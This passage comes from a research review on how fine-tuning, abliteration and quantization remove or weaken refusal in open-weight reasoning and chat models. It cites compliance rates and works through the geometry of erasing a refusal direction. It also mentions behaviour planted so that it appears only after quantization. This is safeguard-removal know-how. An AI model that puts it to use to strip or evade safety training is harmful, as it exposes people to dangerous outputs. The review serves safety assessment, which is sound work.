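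A Mistral chat model that received the same training went from 8 to 78 per cent. It scored lower than the R1 model mainly because it often misunderstood difficult requests and gave irrelevant answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the Mistral model's safety training was stronger. Reasoning seems to have helped the R1 model give harmful answers once it stopped refusing.

In *Illusory Safety* (2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI fine-tuned a larger distilled model, with 70 billion weights, on 3,000 examples, half of them harmless. Its StrongREJECT score rose from at most 6 per cent to more than 80 per cent. The report presents this as a finding about DeepSeek-R1, but the group tested the full R1 only with jailbreak prompts and did not fine-tune it. The result therefore does not show how well full R1 would resist harmful training. There is little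 reason to expect full R1 to resist it better, though, since it seemed somewhat less robust to the jailbreak prompts than the other models in the study.

Another version of the fine-tuned model scored over 93 per cent and refused only 1.7 per cent of requests. When the researchers read its responses, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that its answers were much worse, so they highlighted the lower-scoring version, which typically gave detailed answers, some of them with reasoning. A limit on how much ability the model can lose may matter even more for reasoning models than for chat models, because harmful training can destroy the reasoning that makes them useful.

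Murphy and colleagues obtained similar scores from three closed models that customers could fine-tune through the developers' services. According to their report, the developers could have blocked these attacks with a simple filter on the models' outputs. The developer of an open-weight model cannot filter its outputs when other people run it themselves.

Neither study started from a model that had been given a published safety fine-tune such as STAR-1. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples, and Xu and colleagues needed about a quarter as many to make a distilled R1 model comply with almost every request. The Llama chat models had substantial safety training from their developer, and it still failed in TamperBench. It would be surprising if training on a thousand extra refusals held up much better, though this would be easy to test directly.

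### Willingness and ability

A model that has stopped refusing is dangerous only to the extent that its answers are any good. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, separate the two by estimating a model's effective dangerous capability as

E = a × c,

where a is its accuracy on questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge and c is its compliance rate on dangerous requests. The safety gap is the value of E after someone removes the safeguards minus the value before.

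Two hypothetical models, one small and one large, both comply with 5 per cent of dangerous requests as released and 90 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. The small model answers 40 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and the large one 80 per cent, both before and after fine-tuning.

| Invented model | E before | E after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (a = 0.4) | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0.34 |
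| Large (a = 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.68 |

Fine-tuning reduces refusals by the same amount in both models, but the gap is twice as large in the model with twice as much knowledge. A test of refusals alone would give the two models the same safety rating as each other, both before and after fine-tuning.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy using harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They took whichever of the four options the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal could not lower the accuracy score. To measure compliance, they wrote a separate set of openly dangerous requests.

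They tested Llama-3 chat models with between 1 and 405 billion weights. In biology, accuracy rose from about 55 per cent in the smallest model to about 85 per cent in the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests. After training on 51 harmful examples or another form of safeguard removal, compliance reached as much as 95 per cent. The effective dangerous capability of most released models was below 0.05 whatever their size, but it grew with size once the safeguards were gone. The safety gap therefore widened too, and the group found the same pattern in Qwen2.5. (The 70-billion-weight Llama model was an exception at the start, because it complied unusually often even as released.)

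The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the numbers. Guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so a model that knew nothing and complied with everything would still score 0.25. The two factors also come from different questions. A model may do well on harmless multiple-choice questions and poorly when it has to write out a dangerous procedure, in which case E is too high, as the researchers acknowledge. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the models' answers to open trivia questions by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points, though less in the larger models, while the multiple-choice scores hardly moved. (Abliteration left answer quality almost unchanged.)

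None of these were reasoning models, but the measure should still apply to reasoning models. It suggests that the same loss of refusals matters more as open reasoning models improve. For a small distilled model, the main harm from lost refusals is more likely to be abuse, fraud advice and the like than expert help with weapons.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure US dollar computing budget, who could improve an existing model but not build a comparable one from scratch. That budget covers raising the model's ability as well as removing its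 refusals, so it doesn't conflict with an estimate of tens of dollars for removing refusals alone.

After fine-tuning, the model refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning can remove a strong reasoning model's refusals without weakening its reasoning, although it comes from a company with considerable skill and its own training system.

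In biology, much of the measured gain came from the model becoming willing to answer. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version passed the human experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. Web browsing and extra training added some ability, but the model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed reasoning model that it had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models performed about the same.

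Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The released model never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and fine-tuning raised its scores on professional-level challenges by no more than chance could explain. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. Most failures came from problems that weren't specific to cybersecurity, such as mismanaging time or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

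OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also found that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. That error runs against OpenAI's interest in the result. More seriously, they may not have found the limits of gpt-oss. They had little training data for some skills and gave the model fairly simple tools, and a determined attacker might improve on both.

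Comparing each release with existing open models also has a flaw, acknowledged in the paper, that a series of releases could each add only a little and still reach a dangerous level together. The verdict applies to a model from August 2025, and according to the paper, even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. The finding about refusals is less likely to become outdated because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

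Few other developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations with the most model downloads on the hosting site Hugging Face, and checked the documentation for each one's most popular language model released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI's documentation described tests of deliberate tampering. The other organisations may have run tests without reporting them, and the survey doesn't cover later releases. But the other nine models include DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which most published safety fine-tunes start from.

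## Does abliteration remove refusal from reasoning models?

In the most direct test so far, abliteration removed most refusals from four reasoning models, including one that its developer had trained to reason about safety. Abliteration is less reliable on reasoning models than on chat models and reduces their abilities more. Another comparison seems to show that reasoning models resist it, but most of that apparent resistance has other explanations. No one appears to have abliterated a model with a published safety fine-tune, such as STAR-1 or RealSafe-R1, so the evidence comes from other reasoning models and from chat models.

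### Refusal as a direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found each model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. When they erased this direction from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too, and one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

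A real activation contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the geometry. Suppose the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and a harmful request produces the activation x = (4, 2). The amount of x that lies along r is

x · r = 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.

Erasing the direction means subtracting that amount:

x′ = x − (x · r) r = (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2).

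Now x′ · r = 0.96 − 0.96 = 0, so any part of the model that detects refusal along r gets no signal. The component of x perpendicular to r is unchanged, so if the model represents the harmfulness of the request there, it can still detect the harm.

The example also shows two ways the edit can go wrong. If the model's caution about uncertain claims depends on the first number alone, lowering that number from 4 to 1.6 unintentionally makes the model less cautious. And if some of the model's refusal also depends on the first number, the model may still refuse because that number is not zero. Both problems seem to occur in real models.

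Abliteration makes the change permanent by editing the weights so that the model can no longer write anything along r. On HarmBench, three edited Qwen chat models complied with 78 to 84 per cent of requests, up from less than 10 per cent before the edit. Edited Llama-2 models complied with 61 to 80 per cent without their default system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), but with only 4 to 23 per cent when it was included. Arditi and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can leave the system prompt out.

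### Do reasoning models resist, or do they have less to lose?

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared three chat models with three related reasoning models. Each model underwent abliteration and, separately, harmful fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of StrongREJECT requests that each model refused.

| Model | Before | After abliteration | After harmful fine-tuning |
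|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, chat | 99.4 | 38.7 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 98.4 | 9.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 80.5 | 22.4 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2 | 70.6 | 34.8 |
| Distilled R1-8B | 45.4 | 26.2 | 21.7 |
| Distilled R1-14B | 39.3 | 26.5 | 28.8 |

Abliteration cut refusals by 74.4 per cent on average in the chat models and 29.3 per cent in the reasoning models. Harmful fine-tuning cut them by 62.3 and 45.3 per cent respectively. These are relative cuts, so a fall from 81.2 to 70.6 counts as 13.0 per cent.

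The two distilled R1 models refused fewer than half of the requests before abliteration. Afterwards they refused about 26 per cent, which is within the range of the abliterated chat models, so they were no safer than those models. Their low starting point doesn't fully explain their small relative cuts, since a relative cut is measured against the starting rate. But harmful fine-tuning left them at similar levels, 21.7 and 28.8 per cent. Perhaps the judge marks about a quarter of these models' responses as refusals however the weights are changed. If so, both methods removed most of the refusals they could.

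Before abliteration, the Qwen3-4B reasoning model had a high refusal rate, close to that of the Qwen2.5-14B chat model. Afterwards, it still refused 70.6 per cent of requests, compared with 22.4 per cent for the chat model. Harmful fine-tuning did work on the reasoning model, so its refusals were not hard to remove in general. Either this model resists abliteration in particular, or Halloran's edit did not target the right direction.

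Results from four other reasoning models make it more likely that a direction was missed. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* computed two refusal directions for each model, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations during the trace. The table shows the percentage of 487 harmful and borderline requests that each model refused before and after either direction was removed.

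| Model | Before | Prompt direction removed | Trace direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1-7B | 29.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Distilled R1-8B | 38.7 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B had the highest refusal rate before abliteration and lost nearly all of its refusals. OpenAI had trained it to reason about written safety policies in its trace, so it is the closest available test of whether safe reasoning survives abliteration. The 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, which appears in both studies, kept more than half of its refusals after Halloran's edit but almost none after the trace direction was removed. The studies used different requests, but a gap that large suggests that the choice of direction matters a great deal.

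The figures in this second table probably make the edit look more reliable than it is. The researchers averaged the StrongREJECT scores from repeated attempts at each request and counted a refusal only if the average was below 0.4, which can hide occasional refusals. They also used some of the test requests when choosing the edit. On 24 requests that all four models had refused, the average score after the edit ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, where 1 is full compliance. One version of the edit also left GPT-OSS-20B unable to finish about 40 per cent of its traces, some of which looped endlessly or turned to gibberish. The researchers conclude that the technique works less reliably on reasoning models than on chat models. That seems right, but the lower reliability gives little protection, because someone with the weights can try several edits and keep the one that works best.

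### What happens to the trace

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *First Token Matters*) tested whether a safe trace protects the answer even when the activations have shifted towards compliance. The researchers steered the activations of the 8-billion-weight distilled R1 model away from refusal while it ran, without changing its weights, and controlled which trace it used. The model normally refused all 100 test requests.

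| Trace | Steering during the answer | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0 |
| Original | Yes | 39 |
| None | Yes | 70 |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94 |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48 |

The original trace helped the steered model refuse, as it complied much less often with that trace than with no trace. But when the model wrote a new trace under steering, the new trace made it more likely to comply. Even after the steering had stopped, the model complied with 48 per cent of the requests when given the new trace.

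An abliterated model writes both its trace and its answer with edited weights, so it most resembles the condition that produced 94 per cent compliance, and it probably loses any protection a safe trace gives. The experiment covers only one model. It also includes no run with neither a trace nor steering, so it can't separate the effect of skipping the trace from the effect of steering without one. The classifier that counted refusals agreed with human labels on 86 per cent of 50 responses, which is accurate enough for differences this large.

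*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* prints one trace from before abliteration and one from after it for each of its four models. Before abliteration, GPT-OSS-20B wrote that the request broke its policies and refused. Afterwards, it wrote that the user might have a legitimate or fictional purpose, as in self-jailbreaking, and then gave a harmful answer. Qwen3-8B still wrote that the act was illegal after abliteration, but settled on adding warnings to the instructions. An abliterated model can therefore still recognise harm in its trace after it has stopped refusing.

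In the two distilled R1 models, the reasoning traces changed from the first sentence. The original traces began by describing a worrying question that someone had asked, while the edited models' traces presented the question as the model's own. Small differences like this can determine whether even an unedited model refuses. For one request, the unedited 8-billion-parameter model refused in all 15 attempts when the opening attributed the question to someone else, but had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.98 when the opening presented the question as the model's own. Other openings of the second type had much weaker effects, so the exact wording also matters.

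These before-and-after traces are single examples chosen to illustrate the edit, so they don't show how often an abliterated model's trace still identifies the harm.

### Several directions and many layers

A single direction is a useful but incomplete approximation of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) divided refusals into 11 categories, including safety concerns, missing abilities and vague requests, and computed a direction for each. The directions differed, though those for safety and content policies were relatively close to one another. Adding any of them to the activations had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing them left several components of refusal in place, so removing only one direction may not stop a model from refusing.

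The two directions in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* also generally had low cosine similarity. Reasoning models thus seem to represent refusal differently before and during the trace, which may be why a method designed for chat models works less reliably on them.

In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) studied 24 open models with 0.6 billion to about a trillion weights. They work for a security company, Cracken AI, and wanted models that would help with authorised hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. In five of the models, they compared the refusal directions for different subjects. The directions for violence and illegal goods were nearly the same (cosine similarity 0.94), but the cybersecurity direction was less similar to the others (0.56 to 0.70).

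This partial separation made it possible to remove refusals selectively in at least one model, the trillion-weight Kimi K2. On the company's test set, the share of cybersecurity requests that the model refused fell from 100 to 7 per cent, while it still refused all requests for explicit content and 44 to 88 per cent of requests in other categories. On public benchmarks, refusals of cybercrime requests fell only from 88 to 51 per cent. The edit worked best on requests similar to those the company had used to find the direction.

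Refusal was also spread across many layers. In the most susceptible models, spreading the edit through the model reduced refusal by up to about 70 percentage points more than concentrating it where the refusal signal was strongest. Arditi and colleagues had found that editing a narrow region could be enough to remove refusal in the chat models they studied.

Size did not predict how much refusal a model lost. Refusal fell by at most 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B but 1.4 in Qwen3-14B, and by at most 22.8 in Kimi K2 but zero in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion weights. Hadetskyi and colleagues consider the type of safety training the best predictor. However, models with the same type of training mostly come from the same developer. For example, every model trained with one method belongs to the Qwen3 family, so other features of that family could explain its results.

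In this study, a "resistant" model is one that kept refusing after a single, narrowly aimed edit. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can remove refusals from such models, though across all subjects rather than just one. They deleted any reasoning trace before searching for stock refusal phrases, so their results don't show whether the models' reasoning was safe.

### Are newer models harder to edit?

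The developer of one abliteration method has reported that removing a refusal direction works poorly on the latest models. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer releases. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion weights, and those in the fifth had 7 and 4 billion. Young edited every model with three or four methods that remove refusal directions and one that optimises the weight changes directly. For each method and model, Young made 100 attempts and kept the one with the fewest refusals among those that barely changed how the model began its responses to harmless prompts. A separate judge then counted refusals of 972 harmful requests that were not used in the selection.

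The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. A positive number after editing means the newer model still refused more often than the older one.

| Pair | Unedited | Directions removed (average) | Weight changes optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
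| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim well. The two models refused about equally often before editing, but the newer one kept far more refusals when Young removed directions and slightly fewer under the other method. In the larger Qwen pair, the newer model kept more refusals under the method that was meant to overcome the problem. The newer Mistral model refused more than the older one before editing, but not after editing with either method.

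Many of these differences could be due to chance. Young repeated the whole process for the smallest pair with a different random seed, and the refusal rates of the edited models changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14.2-point difference in the last column disappeared. Young ran each method only once on the larger models. If their results vary as much as the small models' results, only the OLMo increase is clearly larger than chance under both statistical models Young tried.

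The results also depended on the choice of requests. In the Gemma pair, the increase after removing directions came entirely from requests for malicious code, which Young had compiled. On those requests, the newer model kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one, but on the public test sets it kept 6.8 points less.

The releases in a pair also differ in size, architecture and training, so their age may have little to do with the results. In all the Gemma and OLMo models, for instance, a rescaling step after each edited component can restore part of the removed direction. When Young corrected one method for this, refusals fell in all four models, and fell further in the newer ones, but a gap of 57 points remained between the two OLMo models. Newer safety training could also make refusal harder to remove, as some training methods aim to do, but Young did not measure how any model's training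 had affected this.

If a model still refuses requests after a limited number of attempts to abliterate it, that is weak evidence that it resists tampering. A publicly available abliterated copy of Olmo-3.1-32B refused only 0.7 per cent of the requests, with little change in ability, while Young's best version refused 10.8 per cent. Computing time is not much of an obstacle either, since 100 attempts at removing directions from one of the larger models took a median of 18 minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor.

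Young turned reasoning off in every model, so these results belong with the evidence on chat models. It is an open question whether newer models are harder to edit when they write a reasoning trace.

### Effects on ability and judgement

Abliteration usually does less damage to a model's general ability than harmful fine-tuning. These averages come from Halloran's results on seven general tests and two tests of false statements:

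| Change | Chat, abliteration | Chat, harmful fine-tuning | Reasoning, abliteration | Reasoning, harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of general ability (%) | 0.3 | 16.1 | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Errors on TruthfulQA (points) | +2.4 | +10.9 | +4.8 | +7.0 |
| Summaries with factual errors (points) | −3.4 | +40.9 | 0.0 | +41.5 |

Abliteration hardly affected the chat models' general ability, but it reduced the reasoning models' by about 4 per cent. The loss in reasoning ability is probably larger, because most of the general tests consist of short multiple-choice questions. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* used difficult mathematics, science and logic problems instead, and scores typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent of their original value, which suggests that removing refusal also impairs reasoning.

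The damage from harmful fine-tuning is less certain, because Halloran trained every model with the same settings. The TamperBench results suggest that a more careful attacker might preserve more of the model's ability.

The difference in damage affects how useful the edited models are to an attacker. Halloran had each reasoning model try to jailbreak a Llama chat model. Their average success rate was 63.0 per cent before any change, 71.1 per cent after abliteration and 47.9 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. The abliterated Qwen3-4B reasoning model succeeded most often, at 77.5 per cent, although it still refused most of StrongREJECT's requests. A model with a high refusal rate on one test can therefore still be useful for causing harm.

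Abliteration can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a Gemma model and a Qwen model with abliterated copies published by a third party. Each model read the same briefings about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the following week. The models made 21,600 predictions over 18 weeks. The unedited models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

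The abliterated Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen model 7.4 points more often. The difference appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell, so a rising market doesn't explain it. Both abliterated models also used fewer words of uncertainty when they criticised their own decisions. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. None of the models showed any skill at prediction, so the edit changed what they tended to predict without making their predictions more accurate.

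Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism before collecting the data, which makes that result more convincing than the others. However, the third party that edited the models has not fully disclosed its method, so some of the changes may come from something other than removing a refusal direction. The experiment also used a single task, in Polish, and neither model wrote a reasoning trace. In a reasoning model, such a shift could affect every step of a trace, but nobody seems to have measured this.

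## Does quantization weaken refusal?

Quantization can weaken refusal, but it can also strengthen it or leave it almost unchanged. Copies stored in 8 bits usually refuse about as often as the original. At 4 bits the outcome varies from copy to copy, and below 4 bits large losses of refusal become more common. Nearly all of this evidence comes from chat models. One group has tested quantized reasoning models, but nobody appears to have quantized a published safety fine-tune such as STAR-1 or RealSafe-R1 and repeated its safety tests.

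### Rounding weights to a grid

Developers usually release a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization rounds each one to a value on a coarser grid. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the rounded value of a weight x as

Q(x) = s · round((x − z) / s) + z,

where s is the distance between neighbouring grid values and z shifts the whole grid. Four bits can distinguish 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, a rounding error of −0.034. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values, so over the same range the steps are 17 times smaller and the weight becomes about 0.235.

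Each small group of weights has its own grid, which also has to be stored in the file. In one common 4-bit format, every 64 weights share two extra 16-bit numbers, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights then takes about 4.5 gigabytes instead of 16.

The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest grid value. Two popular alternatives, GPTQ and AWQ, first run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to choose rounded values that change its outputs less. The program llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on laptops, has its own formats with names such as Q4_K_M, where the digit is the approximate number of bits per weight. Wee and colleagues point out that standard methods are designed only to reproduce the original model's outputs and give no special priority to preserving refusal.

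### Why borderline requests change first

Suppose a model refuses whenever its score for refusing exceeds its score for complying, so that the margin between them is positive. Here are four invented requests and two invented 4-bit copies of the same model:

| Request | Original margin | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.0 (refuses) | +5.5 (refuses) | +5.6 (refuses) |
| 2 | +0.4 (refuses) | −0.1 (complies) | −0.1 (complies) |
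| 3 | −0.3 (complies) | −0.8 (complies) | +0.2 (refuses) |
| 4 | −5.0 (complies) | −5.5 (complies) | −4.6 (complies) |

No margin moves by more than 0.5, so only the responses to requests 2 and 3 can change. Copy A refuses one request instead of two, so it has become less safe. Copy B responds differently to two of the four requests but refuses as often as the original.

Real models show both patterns. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites an experiment in which the refusals that broke at 4 bits were the model's weakest. Kaya's own 8-bit copies of three chat models behaved like copy B. The judge's verdict changed for 3 to 10 per cent of harmful requests, but the overall rate of harmful responses moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points, which chance could explain. Counting changed responses therefore makes quantization look more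 harmful than it is.

### Good quality scores with fewer refusals

People who quantize a model usually check that it still writes well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether that check is enough to catch weakened refusal. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights, seven llama.cpp precision levels, and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies. Kadadekar measured quality with BERTScore, which scores how close a text is in meaning to a reference text. In nine copies, quality fell by no more than 2 points while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Mistral-7B in Q2_K narrowly missed these thresholds.

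| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
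| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The largest falls in refusal are somewhat suspect. Rounding alone is unlikely to improve a model's writing by 8 points, so something else may have changed in the Llama-3.2-1B copies. Kadadekar added the AWQ and GPTQ copies to an earlier set of llama.cpp results, and a difference in software or prompt format might explain part of both the fall in refusal and the improvement in writing.

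The results also depend on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar used both text patterns and a judge model, and their results differed by 65 points for one copy. By the judge's count, no Q3_K_S copy changed by more than 8.2 points, less than the 13.6 in the table. A second judge model relabelled 11,470 responses and agreed with the first on 89.9 per cent of them. This did not change any of the ten classifications, but no person checked the labels.

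Even so, the smaller falls are enough to support the main conclusion that good quality scores can't replace a safety test. The study compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

### Is rounding error worse than random error?

A 4-bit copy of a model might refuse less because rounding the weights damages safety in particular, or because any change of that size to the weights would reduce refusals. Kaya tried to separate these explanations using three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In one test, the model had to continue a reply that already began with a few compliant words. In the other, it received a jailbreak prompt and wrote the whole reply itself. The table gives the change in the rate of harmful responses, in percentage points, from the original model to the 4-bit copy.

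| Model | Model starts the reply | Compliant start supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −1.6 |

Only Qwen2.5-3B's rise and Llama's fall were statistically significant. Llama's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The size of Qwen2.5-3B's rise is uncertain. Kaya labelled a sample of the responses by hand and estimated a rise of 19.4 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33.

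In the main experiment, the 4-bit copy is W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error. Kaya built W − E, which reverses every error, and six versions with errors of the same size in a random pattern. Kaya made three of these by shuffling the real errors within each small group of weights, and the other three by using random noise.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant start | Llama-3.2-3B, own start |
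|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Halving or doubling the real rounding error also changed behaviour roughly in proportion. With half the error, Llama gave 5.8 points fewer harmful responses, although its predictions of ordinary text barely changed. Kaya concludes that the shifts depend on the specific rounding error, and that neither the number of bits nor the loss of general text quality predicts them.

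This conclusion is sound, but it doesn't mean that rounding is especially bad for safety. If g is the gradient of the refusal margin with respect to the weights, a small error E shifts the margin by about g · E. Reversing E then reverses the shift and doubling E doubles it, whether E comes from rounding or a random number generator. The random versions averaged close to zero partly because their shifts cancelled out. Individually, they moved Llama by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, so the real copy's −10.3 is not far outside their range. Six random versions are too few to show that rounding errors are unusual.

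Kadadekar's measurements inside the models support the same conclusion. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but this pattern was no stronger in the copies that lost refusals than in the rest. Most plausibly, each copy has one fixed error, whose details determine whether refusal rises or falls. Kaya recommends comparing every 4-bit copy with its original. A developer could also prepare a model for disturbances in general, and *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) counts quantization among them.

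### Why studies disagree

The quantization format explains some of the conflict. AWQ reproduced Kaya's shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama, and Q4_K_M reproduced neither. Kadadekar also found that Q4_K_M changed refusal by at most 2.7 points as scored by the judge, compared with 56.8 for AWQ. Two studies of "4-bit quantization" can therefore involve quite different errors.

The effect of quantization also varies by model. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion weights. At 4 bits, four of them refused significantly fewer harmful requests, by up to 18.5 points, and none refused significantly more. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Even at 8 bits, one model's refusal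 rate for harmful requests rose by about 10 points.

Abbas and colleagues' main subject is the judge. If π is the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that a detector catches, and c the share of other responses that it correctly leaves out, the measured rate is

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

Suppose a model refuses 60 per cent of requests both before and after quantization, and the refusal detector has no false positives. If the detector catches 80 per cent of refusals each time, the measured rate stays at 48 per cent and the study correctly reports no change. But if the quantized model words its refusals differently and the detector catches only 70 per cent of them, the measured rate falls to 42 per cent and the study wrongly reports a loss of safety.

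Real detectors easily make this kind of mistake. In a hand-labelled sample that deliberately included responses likely to fool the detector, a typical list of refusal phrases caught only a third of the refusals, partly because one family of models used curly apostrophes and the list used straight ones. With a corrected list, refusal across the eight models fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. After adjustment to human labels, refusal fell by 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6. The adjustment assumes that the detectors err equally often at both precisions, and a 2.6-point difference between the error rates at the two precisions would be enough to erase the rise in compliance.

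Some studies also mix quantization with further training. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama-2 chat model's harmful compliance rose from 0.3 per cent to between 16.9 and 42.4 per cent under four 4-bit methods, using harmless data where a method needed any. Three of these methods also train the model, and training on harmless data can weaken refusal even without quantization. Under these three, the 8-bit models complied nearly as often as the 4-bit ones (15.1 to 41.7 per cent), which suggests that training caused most of the increase. The fourth method, AWQ, involves no training, but Chen and colleagues tested it with altered sampling settings that made even the original model comply with about 25 per cent of requests. AWQ itself therefore raised compliance by about 17 percentage points in that test, rather than 42.

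Quantizing to fewer bits weakened refusal more under every method. In a separate comparison, harmful compliance under AWQ rose from 17.4 per cent at 4 bits to 29.5 per cent at 3 bits and 38.6 per cent at 2 bits.

Accidents aren't the only concern, because researchers have shown that someone can plant harmful behaviour that appears only after quantization.

### Reasoning models

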